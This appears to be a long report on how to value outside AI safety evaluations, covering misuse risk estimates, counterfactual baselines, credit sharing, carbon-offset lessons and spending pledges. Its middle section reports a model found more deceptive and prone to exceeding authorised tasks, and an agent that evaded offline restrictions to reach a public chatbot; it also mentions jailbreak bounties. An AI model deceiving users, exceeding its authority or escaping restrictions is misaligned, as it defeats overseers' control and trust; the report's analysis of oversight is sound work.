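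Records of past incidents are better for common harms than for rare ones. Even for cybercrime, which is common, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports that the public data is poor. Attackers publish little and mostly mention their successes, while victims may hide attacks to protect their reputations. Without data on failed attacks, an analyst can't calculate how often attacks succeed.

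When there are too few records to estimate a risk, analysts ask experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic, by accident or on purpose, that killed more than 100,000. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI system could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025, though most of the experts had expected this to happen only after 2030. Their estimates of what AI could do were out of date within months, which is a reason for caution about their estimates of the danger.

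The same survey can help estimate the value of safeguards. The experts put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They put it at 0.4% if developers also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. For an epidemic costing $1 trillion, that reduction would be worth $8.5 billion a year.

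*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) examines how much a real test result changes such estimates. In the test, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Of those with both language models and the internet, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. The difference was not statistically significant. Forecasters had predicted 27% and 12% respectively. Virologists were the least accurate, predicting 40% and 30%, and people with good records in general forecasting were the most accurate.

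After learning the trial's result, 26 of 65 forecasters lowered their estimate of the chance of a major outbreak in 2028, nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That drop could change the decision of a regulator that would act at 0.25%, but not of one that would act only at 1%. The trial used models from mid-2025, so its result is only weak evidence about current ones.

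Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters in advance how they would respond to different results. Their median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7% if the results showed that language models made novices five times as likely to succeed. Before paying for a test, a developer could similarly ask its board to write down what it would do after each possible result. If the board would release the model in every case, the developer should either skip the test or reconsider how it makes the decision.

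Some analysts break a risk into parts that are easier to estimate. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) does this for viruses engineered by individuals or very small groups. He estimates how many people could make one, how many would evade the authorities, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would start an epidemic and how many people would die. If AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack, his estimate of the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That means about 12,000 more expected deaths a year, or roughly $100 billion in damage. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) reports expected casualties per incident, so a user would also need to know how often incidents happen.

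Murray and colleagues built nine models of cyberattacks. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the yearly attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, they collected estimates from nine human experts and from a language model simulating five experts. The humans expected AI to raise the total risk far more than the simulated experts did, in some comparisons by over ten times as much. For two of the nine scenarios, the simulated experts' answers implied that current AI makes attacks less harmful. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model's tendency to give narrower ranges than the data it had been shown. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

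Estimates of biological risk also vary enormously:

| Estimate | Middle value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 (Parry and colleagues, first survey) | 0.3% | 0.005% to 1% (middle half of forecasters) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic from a small-scale attack with AI help (Righetti) | 1.0% | 0.15% to 13% (90% interval) |
| The same, according to Righetti's 11 reviewers | 0.6% | 0.1% to 3.3% (90% interval) |
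| Expected deaths a year from such attacks (Righetti) | 14,000 | 1,200 to 305,000 (90% interval) |

These ranges are wide enough to reverse decisions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as $100 billion in damage, and Righetti concludes that his scenario would qualify. His reviewers' middle estimates imply about 6,000 extra deaths a year, or roughly $50 billion at the same value per death, which is below the threshold. For an outbreak costing $1 trillion, the forecasts in the first row imply an expected loss of between $50 million and $10 billion, and that range covers only the middle half of the forecasters.

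Such models are still useful for finding out where people disagree. If two experts agree on everything except how many people would attempt an attack, more tests of the AI model won't settle their argument.

### Whether results change decisions

The value of a test depends on whether the developer will act on the result, so the developer's past behaviour is relevant evidence. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that internal tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor and inclined to go beyond its authorised tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users what it had done. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive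 Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not identify.

This is good evidence that tests can stop a release, but it doesn't show how much these tests were worth. Calculating that would require estimating the harm the model would have caused and the revenue OpenAI gave up. OpenAI was also under heavy scrutiny after a summer of incidents, so it may have taken the results more seriously than it would have a year earlier.

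Monitoring during training can also change decisions. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes how an agent that was supposed to work offline got around OpenAI's restrictions on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. An alert came after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then paused training, evaluation and use of tools for its most powerful models until it had better precautions. An alert is worth less the longer the developer takes to respond, because an agent can do a lot of damage in two and a half hours.

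OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September despite rating its hacking ability "critical". It restricted access to the model's strongest hacking abilities, so the rating may have changed the terms of the release. Mint also reports that the UK AI Security Institute found the model more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. It is unclear whether that finding affected OpenAI's plans.

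Nobody can calculate from these cases how often developers act on bad results, because a cancelled launch makes the news but a warning that managers quietly overrule may never become public. A funder could ask a developer to list its last twenty serious findings and what it did about each. If it acted on five, the first estimate for the invented test would be a quarter of $10.2 million, or about $2.6 million.

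### Catastrophic losses

A very large loss can dominate the calculation even if it is extremely unlikely. *Dark Speculation* (2025) considers a simple model from insurance, in which harmful events happen at random and each causes a random amount of damage. The expected yearly loss is the average number of events per year multiplied by the average damage. One $1 trillion event every thousand years therefore counts the same as a $1 billion loss every year. Insurers can use records of past fires to estimate how often houses burn down, but there is no such record for an AI catastrophe. People also have to think of the possible events before they can estimate how often they happen.

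Suppose that releasing a flawed build 4.2.1 would cause the usual $200 million of harm and also carry a tiny chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe:

| Chance of catastrophe if a flawed model is released | Expected harm from a flawed model | Best choice without the test | Best choice after a clean report | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $201 million | Release | Release | $10.3 million |
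| 1 in 10,000 | $300 million | Either (both cost $30 million) | Release | $16.2 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1.2 billion | Delay | Delay | Zero |

In the last row, a team that finds only 60% of flaws can't make the model safe enough to release. A team that found 88% could, and its test would be worth about $13 million. So when a catastrophe is possible, an ordinary test may be worthless even though a better one is worth far more than its price.

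Nobody can say with confidence whether the true chance of catastrophe is one in a million or one in a thousand, so it is more useful to find the point at which the decision changes. In this example, a clean report from the 60% team no longer justifies release if the chance exceeds about one in 2,000. The developer's board needs good reasons to believe that the chance is below this threshold, but it doesn't need an exact figure. If its advisers can't agree on whether the chance is below the threshold, the board should delay release or pay for a better test.

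The formula also gives a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 trillion the same weight as a certain loss of $1 billion. A society could reasonably consider the first worse, because it can recover from many billion-dollar losses but may not recover from some catastrophes. The developer's incentives barely change in either case. If bankruptcy limits its losses to $40 million, the test is worth only $0.6 million to the developer in all three rows.

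## Estimating what would have happened without the work

Valuing the outside test at $10.2 million assumes that nobody else would have found the flaw in time. That assumption is generous to the outside team, because the developer has its own testers and other assessors sell similar tests.

If an assessor finds a flaw in a model and the developer repairs it before it hurts anyone, the harm prevented can't be observed. Comparing the developer with others helps only a little, because no other company has the same model, staff and safeguards. Anyone who claims credit for the test therefore has to describe what would have happened without it, which is called the baseline, and give reasons for believing that description. The people who know most about the baseline often have an interest in it. The assessor gets more credit if the flaw would have led to a disaster, while the head of the developer's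 testing team looks better if her own staff would soon have found it.

### What might have happened instead

Three alternatives come up most often:

- **The developer's staff would have found the flaw.** Their test plans are the best evidence. If they had already scheduled tests in Welsh for the following week, an outside team that found a weakness in Welsh saved the developer a few days.
- **The developer would have hired another assessor.** Competing bids and earlier contracts can show who was available and how good they were.
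- **The flaw would have surfaced harmlessly after release.** A customer might have reported it, and the developer might have repaired it before anyone was hurt.

In the invented case, finding every serious flaw would be worth $17 million. Suppose the developer's staff would find half of such flaws, which is worth $8.5 million, and the outside team would find 60%. How much the outsiders add depends on how far the two groups find the same flaws:

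| Who finds a serious flaw | If their finds are independent | If the outsiders find everything the staff would |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 30% | 50% |
| Only the outsiders | 30% | 10% |
| Only the staff | 20% | 0% |
| Nobody | 20% | 40% |
| Value the outsiders add | $5.1 million | $1.7 million |

The outsiders could add as much as $8.5 million if they found every flaw the staff missed. The developer can estimate how much the two groups' findings overlap by testing both on the same planted flaws. With ten planted flaws, each one that only the outsiders find adds $1.7 million to the estimate, so one lucky find changes it a lot.

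The other two alternatives lower the value further. If the developer would otherwise have hired a cheaper team that finds 40% of flaws, independently of the staff, that team would have added $3.4 million, so choosing the better one adds only $1.7 million. A funder who cares about the whole industry should also ask what the cheaper team did instead. If it tested another company's model, the public gained something from that.

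Finding a flaw early is a net loss if it would have surfaced harmlessly, because the developer pays $30 million for the delay and avoids no harm. If one flaw in five were like this, and the rest still caused $200 million of harm each, the value of the outsiders' work would fall from $5.1 million to $3.9 million.

### Dividing the credit

If the staff and the outsiders find flaws independently of each other, together they find 80% of serious flaws, which is worth $13.6 million. Without the outsiders, $5.1 million of this would be lost, and without the staff, $3.4 million. These two marginal values add up to only $8.5 million because neither includes the flaws that both groups would find, which would be missed only if both groups were absent.

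Adding up what each group could achieve alone gives $18.7 million ($10.2 million plus $8.5 million), which is too high because it counts the shared flaws twice.

The Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, divides the total by averaging what each participant adds over every order in which they could join:

- The outsiders add $10.2 million if they come first and $5.1 million if they come second, so their share is $7.65 million.
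- The staff add $8.5 million if they come first and $3.4 million if they come second, so their share is $5.95 million.

The shares add up to $13.6 million. Each group gets the full value of the flaws that only it finds and half the value of the flaws both find. This is a reasonable way to divide a bonus or to credit both groups in an annual report without double counting.

The Shapley share is a poor guide to whether to hire the outsiders. If they found everything the staff would and only a little more, their share would still be $5.95 million, although hiring them would add only $1.7 million. A developer that paid them $3 million based on that share would lose $1.3 million. Funders deciding where to spend the next dollar need the marginal value, which in this case is the $1.7 million.

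The shares also depend on who is counted as a participant. The findings are worth nothing unless the developer's board acts on them. Adding the board as a third participant gives it $7.65 million, cuts the outsiders' share to $3.4 million and leaves the staff with $2.55 million. Everyone's work is the same in both calculations, so people who publish Shapley shares should say whom they included and why.

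### Whether developers would pay for the work anyway

The calculation so far treats the staff's efforts as fixed. In 2026, some people in the AI safety field argued that developers adjust their own spending when outsiders offer help. Safety work benefits a developer commercially by protecting its reputation and helping it avoid lawsuits and regulation. The developer will therefore spend on safety until another dollar there brings in no more than another dollar spent on making models more capable. If a donor pays for work that the developer would have bought, the developer can spend that money elsewhere. The total amount of safety work then stays the same, and the developer may use the savings to compete harder.

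This argument assumes, among other things, that the developer has enough commercial reason to buy the work itself. In the invented case, outsiders would bear most of the harm, so each flaw the developer catches saves it only $10 million. Its staff already find half of the flaws, so the outside test would save it $300,000 on average, less than the $400,000 fee. A developer that counted only these savings would not buy the test. A donor who paid the fee would therefore not displace any of the developer's spending, and would create $5.1 million of value, nearly all of it for outsiders.

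The developer might still buy the test for other reasons, perhaps because large customers demand an outside report. In that case, a donor who paid the fee would be giving the developer $400,000. A donor therefore has to find out why developers buy a particular kind of test before deciding whether to fund it.

Another assumption is that the outside work and the developer's own work are interchangeable. Suppose the developer responded to a free outside test by stopping its own tests. The detection rate would still rise from 50% to 60%, because the outsiders are better, so the test would add $1.7 million. Independence is even harder to replace, because sceptical readers won't accept a developer's own report as an outside opinion, however many testers it hires. A developer buying for commercial reasons may prefer a lenient assessor, so a donor could improve the work by paying for a stricter one.

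The argument also depends on the assumption that developers carefully optimise their safety budgets. Managers may not know what another dollar of testing would earn, and they may be unable to hire the specialists they want at any price. Developers could help show how much displacement occurs by publishing what they spent on testing before and after a donor arrived. The argument's proponents accept that it applies much less to work aimed at preventing catastrophes, and that people who care about safety may do better work than commercial incentives alone would produce.

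A related argument is that preventing a small incident may achieve little in the long run, because it also prevents the reaction to that incident. Visible incidents worry companies and governments, which then put more effort into safety. As that effort reduces incidents, the worry fades and the effort declines. Events since July 2026 fit the claim that incidents lead to more safety effort, since OpenAI and Anthropic promised to give embedded assessors access within two months of the attack on Hugging Face. Other explanations also fit, including pressure from competitors and new laws.

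Letting a known flaw through in the hope that a scandal will lead to better policy would be a mistake, because the harm to its victims would be fairly certain and the better policy might never follow. A failure also couldn't prompt better policy if an AI system became able to take control the first time it failed seriously, because nobody could then respond. Assessments can also create warnings as well as prevent them. A published report that agents could break into other companies' systems gives a legislator much of the information that a real break-in would, without anyone being attacked.

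### Whether assessments could do more harm than good

The LessWrong post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* goes further and argues that outside evaluation may help AI developers at the public's expense. It says tests can reduce the risk of human extinction only where the law forces developers to act on the results. Without such a law, it argues, evaluators use up money and talent that could have gone into campaigning for one. They also shift the burden of proof, so that outsiders must show that a particular model is dangerous instead of developers having to show that their research won't cause a catastrophe. Evaluators depend on developers for access and seldom mention extinction, and the post argues that policymakers take this silence as a sign that matters are under control.

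The post's author advises ControlAI, a campaign group that the post recommends to donors as an alternative, and so has an interest in the conclusion. The objection still matters for valuation because it would make the value of some tests negative. Suppose a binding law would prevent $500 million of harm. If publishing a clean report lowered the chance of that law by just over one percentage point, the loss would cancel the $5.1 million that the test adds. Raising the chance by the same amount would double the test's value. A small political effect in either direction could therefore outweigh the test's value for build 4.2.1, and nobody can measure that effect so precisely.

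Critics of the post reply that existing assessors make binding rules easier to pass. A legislator who wants compulsory audits needs to know what an auditor would do, how long it would take and who could do it. If assessors have already worked this out, the law mainly has to require their work. The history of US drug regulation gives this some support. In 1938 Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe, and in 1962 that they were effective, so the burden of proof moved to the companies in stages as the regulator gained experience. But each law also followed public outrage over a disaster, which suggests that experienced assessors may not be enough.

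The post's author believed that no outside evaluation had ever blocked or delayed a model. After the post appeared, Illinois made audits compulsory for large developers, which weakens the claim that evaluation has no legal force behind it. The law doesn't refute the objection, because an Illinois auditor has no power to stop a release. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't refute it either, because that decision followed internal tests.

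A commenter on the post adds that telling someone unfamiliar with AI that a model "can't cause catastrophe Z yet" could make them complacent, and that they might later regret having listened. Assessors can reduce this risk by saying what they did not test and by refusing to call a model safe, as the UK AI Security Institute does. They can also say publicly which results should stop a release. An assessor that never does so, and lets developers display its name as a partner, is much more open to the objection.

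Whether a donor should fund assessors or campaigners depends largely on what the donor would otherwise do with the money. A donor who would never fund a campaign takes no money from campaigners by funding assessors, but if the two compete for the same grant, the donor has to compare them directly.

### What happened when carbon markets certified counterfactuals

Carbon markets have been certifying estimates of what would have happened without a project for two decades. A carbon offset is a credit for one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project is supposed to have kept out of the atmosphere. A polluter that buys the credit may emit another tonne. If the project would have gone ahead without the money from credits, it isn't "additional", and selling its credits raises total emissions.

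The largest scheme, the Clean Development Mechanism, grew out of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol. A developer of wind farms in India, for example, first sought approval from the Indian government. A private verifier then checked whether the project was additional, and an international board made the final decision. The usual test compared the project's expected return with a benchmark. With a benchmark of 12%, a wind farm expected to earn 11% without credits and 13% with them would pass.

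The applicant supplied the forecasts behind those figures, and officials often had no way to check them. A wind farm developer who expected 12.5% without credits could also pass by slightly understating the wind and reporting 11.5%.

In *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025) tested the scheme's decisions without knowing any wind farm's true return. They compiled data on 1,346 Indian wind farms, 476 of which had registered for credits. They looked for pairs of farms built in the same state and year where the one without credits was smaller, in a less windy place and further from the grid. If investors built the worse farm without credits, they would very probably have built the better one without them too.

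In one pair from 2011, a large wind farm at Jangi in Gujarat received carbon credits. Investors built a farm less than a tenth of its size ten miles away, at Surajbari, without credits. The smaller farm was three miles further from a substation and was expected to produce about 5% less power per unit of capacity.

Of the 476 farms with credits, 257 had at least one such inferior farm nearby. Those 257 accounted for 52% of the credits approved for Indian wind farms, or about 27 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. This is a minimum estimate, because a farm could have been viable without credits even if nobody built a worse one nearby. Calel and colleagues chose Indian wind power because experts expected the scheme to do well there.

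They also compared the scheme with 100,000 simulated lotteries that assigned the same number of registrations at random. In 99.6% of the lotteries, these obviously viable farms received fewer credits than under the real scheme.

The main objection is that the farms with credits could have had hidden costs. If so, approved projects that nobody built should often look as attractive as the completed ones. Only 6.8% of about 200 such projects did, compared with 54% of the completed farms. The result is weaker under stricter comparisons. When Calel and colleagues compared farms only within the same village and year, they could identify just 13% as obviously viable. When they assumed that each of these farms would have been built without credits, but smaller, the wasted credits fell to about 8 million tonnes and the scheme usually beat the lottery. The evidence that many farms didn't need the credits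 is therefore stronger than the evidence that officials did worse than chance.

The study can't rule out wider benefits, for instance if the credits helped establish an Indian wind industry. To make up for the waste, each credit given to the remaining farms would have had to save 2.12 tonnes instead of one.

*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined research that used experiments or credible comparison groups to assess 2,346 projects, not just wind farms. The projects had received almost a billion credits, and less than 16% of these credits represented real reductions.

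| Type of project | Share of credits that were real reductions |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making refrigerants | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF6, an industrial gas | 16% |
| Efficient cooking stoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | No statistically significant reduction |
| Changing how American forests are managed | No statistically significant reduction |

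Probst and colleagues counted the last two as zero. That may be too low, since a study can miss a small effect, but they also left out several problems that would have lowered the total, such as forests later burning down.

The credits failed for different reasons. American landowners enrolled forests they had logged less than their neighbours for decades. Because the scheme compared them with the regional average, they earned credits without changing anything. Most stove projects relied on surveys, in which people may give the answer they think the interviewer wants. When researchers in India randomly gave new stoves to some of 187 households, there was no significant difference in how much wood the two groups burned, and 40% of the households with new stoves kept using the old ones. Some chemical plants produced more waste gas once they could earn credits for destroying it.

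Independent researchers also disagreed about the baseline. Two teams assessed the same 26 forest projects using satellite data and comparable land. One concluded that 10.5% of the credits were real, and the other 18.5%. Most of the credits weren't real under either estimate, but a buyer paying only for real reductions would have paid about 76% more under the higher one.

These problems could return in newer markets. According to VoxDev, a development economics website, the Paris Agreement and recent Chinese and Indian schemes all allow offset trading under rules similar to the old ones.

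### Credits for safety work

If a government or an industry body gave developers credits for additional safety work, or investors traded certificates for its impact, the forest owners' strategy would be the easiest to copy. A developer that already tested more than the average company could claim the difference as additional without changing what it does. It would also know far more than the certifier about its own plans, so its claim that "we would not have run this test without the credit" would be as hard to check as the forecasts for an Indian wind farm.

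Verifiers might be no stricter. Applicants to the Clean Development Mechanism chose and paid their own verifiers, as firms in Gujarat did with their pollution auditors. The verifiers passed nearly every project that had its government's approval. An organisation later graded four of the largest verifiers and gave one a D, one an E and two an F. The board that oversaw them approved more than 95% of the requests it received. It had to decide about five a day, so it could hardly have repeated the verifiers' work.

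A scheme that paid for each repaired flaw could tempt a developer to behave like the chemical plants. The developer could skip its own early checks, let an outside team find the obvious weaknesses and then claim credits for repairing them, all without inserting any flaws on purpose.

The damage from a false credit would depend on what the credit allowed its owner to do. It would waste money if credits were only a form of praise, but it would increase the danger if they let a developer do less testing of its own. In the invented case, suppose the outside test would have happened anyway, but the developer received a credit for it and used that credit to cancel its staff's tests. The value of the testing would fall from $13.6 million to $10.2 million.

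Certifiers would also have less to measure than officials assessing a wind farm, who at least know from its electricity meter how much power it produced. No meter records the attacks that a safeguard prevented, so the certifier would have to estimate the harm both with and without the test.

Restricting credits to work with no commercial use would help. The HFC-23 projects did best partly because a factory has little reason to destroy the gas unless somebody pays or forces it to. Probst and colleagues recommend limiting carbon credits to project types that are very likely to be additional. For AI, these might include testing for harms that fall almost entirely on outsiders, or publishing findings that embarrass the developer. Tests that large customers already demand should not qualify. But even when a project is additional, its results can be exaggerated, as they were at the HFC-23 plants,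 so the scheme would also need to check how much each project achieved.

### Designs that make the baseline measurable

It is much easier to estimate what would have happened without a test if somebody plans for it before the test begins.

**Random assignment.** A funder could randomly choose which eligible models get an outside test and then compare the two groups, but for the most advanced models the groups would be far too small. In the invented case, the staff alone would find a serious flaw in 5% of models, and the staff and outsiders together in 8%. A study would need more than 1,000 models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Planting flaws makes the comparison feasible because every test then includes a flaw to find. The staff alone should find 50% of the planted flaws, and the staff and outsiders together 80%, so about 40 flaws in each group would be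 enough.

Funders of smaller projects can use lotteries more directly. Suppose a fund has 40 applications of similar quality and money for 20. It could choose 20 at random and check a year later how many of the other 20 went ahead with somebody else's money. If 12 did, about 60% of the funded projects would probably have happened without the grant. Rejected applications can be informative even without a lottery. For example, Calel and colleagues found 124 wind farms that investors had built after failing to get credits. This evidence is less reliable, because the rejected projects may have differed from the successful ones from the start.

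**Staggered introduction.** If every developer will eventually have to undergo audits, a regulator could choose at random which ones start first. Suppose an outside team runs the same secret set of attacks against all the developers' models before the audits begin and again a year later. The success rate falls from 20% to 8% for developers that started early, and from 20% to 14% for those still waiting. The waiting developers improved by six percentage points without audits, so the audits account for roughly six of the early group's twelve points. Counting reported flaws instead would be misleading, because audits lead people to look harder and report more.

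Because there are only a handful of large developers, one unusual company could determine the result. Developers waiting for an audit may also improve because they know it is coming, which would make the comparison understate the audits' effect. A single developer could avoid some of these problems by introducing outside tests to its products in random order, although it may quickly apply lessons from one product to the others.

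**Sealed findings and forecasts.** Before the outside team reports, the developer's staff could give a referee a sealed, dated list of every weakness they know about, with steps to reproduce each one, and the tests they still plan to run. Suppose the outsiders report six weaknesses and the sealed list contains two of them. The other four were new to the developer, though the staff might have found some of them later. To learn how many, the referee could hold back the outside report for two weeks before release while the staff finish their planned tests. This would cause little disruption if the work fitted into the existing schedule, but the referee would have to pass on at once any weakness that also affected a model already in use.

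The board could seal its own plan as well, stating when it would release the model and with which safeguards if there were no outside test. If it then releases the model on that date with those safeguards, the test didn't change the release. Staff could also forecast their chance of finding a serious flaw without help. The referee could compare these forecasts with what staff find in models randomly chosen to receive no outside test.

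Developers could manipulate a sealed list. Staff who wanted the credit might fill it with vague suspicions, such as "the safeguards may fail in some languages", so the referee should count only weaknesses that somebody can reproduce. A developer seeking credits for additional work might instead leave known weaknesses off. The referee can catch some of this by comparing the list with the developer's dated internal bug reports.

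## Putting a price on the work

Professional valuers have three main ways to estimate what something is worth. In the cost approach, they add up what it would cost to produce it again. In the market approach, they look at what buyers pay for comparable things. In the income approach, they estimate the benefit it will bring, which for a safety test is mostly harm avoided. The three approaches give very different figures for the invented test.

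### Three figures for one test

Suppose the outside team charges exactly what the test costs it:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Ten testers, 600 hours in total at $250 an hour | $150,000 |
| Planning, scoring guide and report, 300 hours at $250 | $75,000 |
| Two outside chemists, 100 hours in total at $300 | $30,000 |
| Computing and secure equipment | $25,000 |
| Overhead, such as insurance, training and idle time between contracts | $120,000 |
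| Total | $400,000 |

With overhead, the team's own time costs about $380 an hour. For a rough comparison, AVERI sought $13 million to cover 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. If that money covers two years, that is about $260 for each hour a staff member works.

The cost approach values a test by what went into it, regardless of the results. Thirty rewordings of one idea take a tester about as long as thirty different ideas, so a poor test can cost as much as a good one. The approach also makes a slow team's work look more valuable than a fast team's.

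The market price is probably between $300,000 and $600,000, the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for an audit at the lowest assurance level. The hypothetical team had less access than that level requires, so a careful buyer might aim for the lower end.

The income approach gives several figures, depending on whose benefit counts and who else might have found the flaw:

| What the developer would have had without this test | Benefit to the developer | Benefit to everyone |
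|---|---|---|
| No other testing | $0.6 million | $10.2 million |
| Its own staff, who find half of serious flaws | $0.3 million | $5.1 million |
| Its own staff and a cheaper outside team | $0.1 million | $1.7 million |

Which figure to use depends on the payment:

| Purpose | Suitable figure | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Reimbursement | Documented cost | $400,000 |
| Procurement | The price of comparable work, up to the buyer's own benefit | $300,000 at most, if the developer has its own testers |
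| Grant | Cost for the size of the grant, and added public benefit for the choice of project | $400,000, for a benefit of $5.1 million |
| Tax credit | A share of documented cost | $120,000 at a rate of 30% |
| Damages claim | The loss that careful work would have prevented | $10 million for the developer |

A donor who chose the test for its $5.1 million benefit should still pay only $400,000. Paying the team the full benefit would use up money that could buy eleven more tests.

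Tax officials can check invoices but not what a developer would have done without a credit. In the invented example, the developer gains $300,000 from a test that costs $400,000, so a credit changes its decision only if the rate is above 25%. Developers that would have bought the test anyway would also claim the credit. A government could limit this waste by giving the credit only for spending above a company's past level, as the United States does in the regular version of its research tax credit.

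For the damages claim, suppose the team carelessly missed a flaw that a careful team would have found. The developer lost $40 million instead of spending $30 million on a delay, so the carelessness cost it $10 million. This is close to the $10.2 million benefit only by coincidence, because a court looks at one actual loss while the income approach averages over all possible outcomes. The contract may also cap what the team owes, and injured customers would have to claim separately for their losses.

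### Pledges to spend on safety

Companies often describe their commitment to safety by the resources they plan to give it. In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to that amount. They said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 and did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

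One of these people said that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%. Suppose the computing power it had secured by July 2023 amounted to 100 units a year. Over four years, the team should have received 80 units if the promise meant 20% each year, but only 20 if it meant 5% each year. OpenAI could also have planned to provide 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and most of the total in the fourth. In that case, nobody could have proved before 2027 that it had given the team too little.

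The promise also covered only computing power secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total later grew tenfold, 20% of the old amount would be 2% of the new one. In April 2026 the New Yorker reported, as summarised by Tech Brew, that the team had received around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. Comparing that figure with the promise requires knowing which total it is a percentage of. Old chips also do less work than new ones, so counting chips would overstate how much computing power the team received.

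OpenAI could argue that safety work elsewhere in the company should count towards the 20%. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", and a company could describe almost any work on its products as safety-adjacent.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest $1 billion or more over five years, a commitment that can also be read in several ways. Anthropic wrote that the money was for "building capacity in this area", meaning embedded evaluation. Accenture's press release described the same $1 billion as money for "AI safety", a much wider field, and a line above the text used the still broader phrase "building AI safely", which an AI developer could apply to nearly everything it does. Accenture also included a standard legal warning that its forward-looking statements are not promises. Spread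 evenly over five years, $1 billion is $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion.

Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) added the two sums in its headline. That could count some money twice, because Anthropic is paying Accenture for its work. Suppose Anthropic pays Accenture $600 million and spends $400 million on its own staff, while Accenture spends the $600 million and another $400 million of its own. Each company can truthfully report spending $1 billion, but together they have spent $1.4 billion.

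Relabelling can inflate a total much more. Suppose a developer announces that it spends $100 million a year on safety:

| Work | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to follow instructions | $30 million | $40 million |
| Preventing fraud and protecting accounts | $25 million | $30 million |
| Filtering offensive answers | $8 million | $10 million |
| Research on keeping models under human control | $11 million | $12 million |
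| Testing for dangerous abilities | $7 million | $8 million |
| Total | $81 million | $100 million |

The first three rows are mostly ordinary product work, which customers would demand from any developer. The last two rows total $20 million, only $2 million more than last year. If the developer kept spending at this level, it could announce a "$500 million investment in safety over five years" while spending only $10 million more on its most important safety work than it would have at last year's rate.

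Some product work does reduce serious harm. A model that follows instructions reliably is less likely to delete a hospital's records by mistake. But if a developer could count the whole cost of such work, its safety total would rise whenever it trained a larger model. A pledge needs accounting rules that outsiders can check:

1. The company defines qualifying work before it spends the money. Where work has two purposes, it counts only what it would save by dropping the safety part.
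2. It publishes last year's spending by the same definition and reports the increase separately.
3. A pledge of computing power gives a yearly amount in a standard unit that allows for the age of the chips. A percentage also needs a stated total and date.
4. Partners subtract payments to each other before adding up their spending, as a parent company does with its subsidiaries.
5. The company reports money it has spent, separately from budgets and expectations, and an outside accountant checks the figures each year.
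6. It values donated model access at what the access costs to provide. Otherwise, access that costs $300,000 to provide and sells for $1 million would count as a $1 million contribution.

These rules would establish how much the company spent and on what. A developer could follow all six and still waste the money.

### What the market pays

Market prices are a weak guide to the value of safety tests because there are few buyers and sellers and most contracts are private. Public tenders are more open. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, in six lots that covered risks such as weapons, hacking and loss of control. That averages €1.5 million per lot, but the work included developing tests and advising officials, so it isn't the price of one round of red-teaming.

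An assessor's fee may reflect how it funds itself more than what its findings are worth. METR was not paid for its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, but the assessment still had value. Accenture's work for Anthropic is paid, but that doesn't show it will be better.

Bounties are the most visible prices. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person who could use a single reusable attack to get ChatGPT agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, to answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 that year for similar attacks on its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons.

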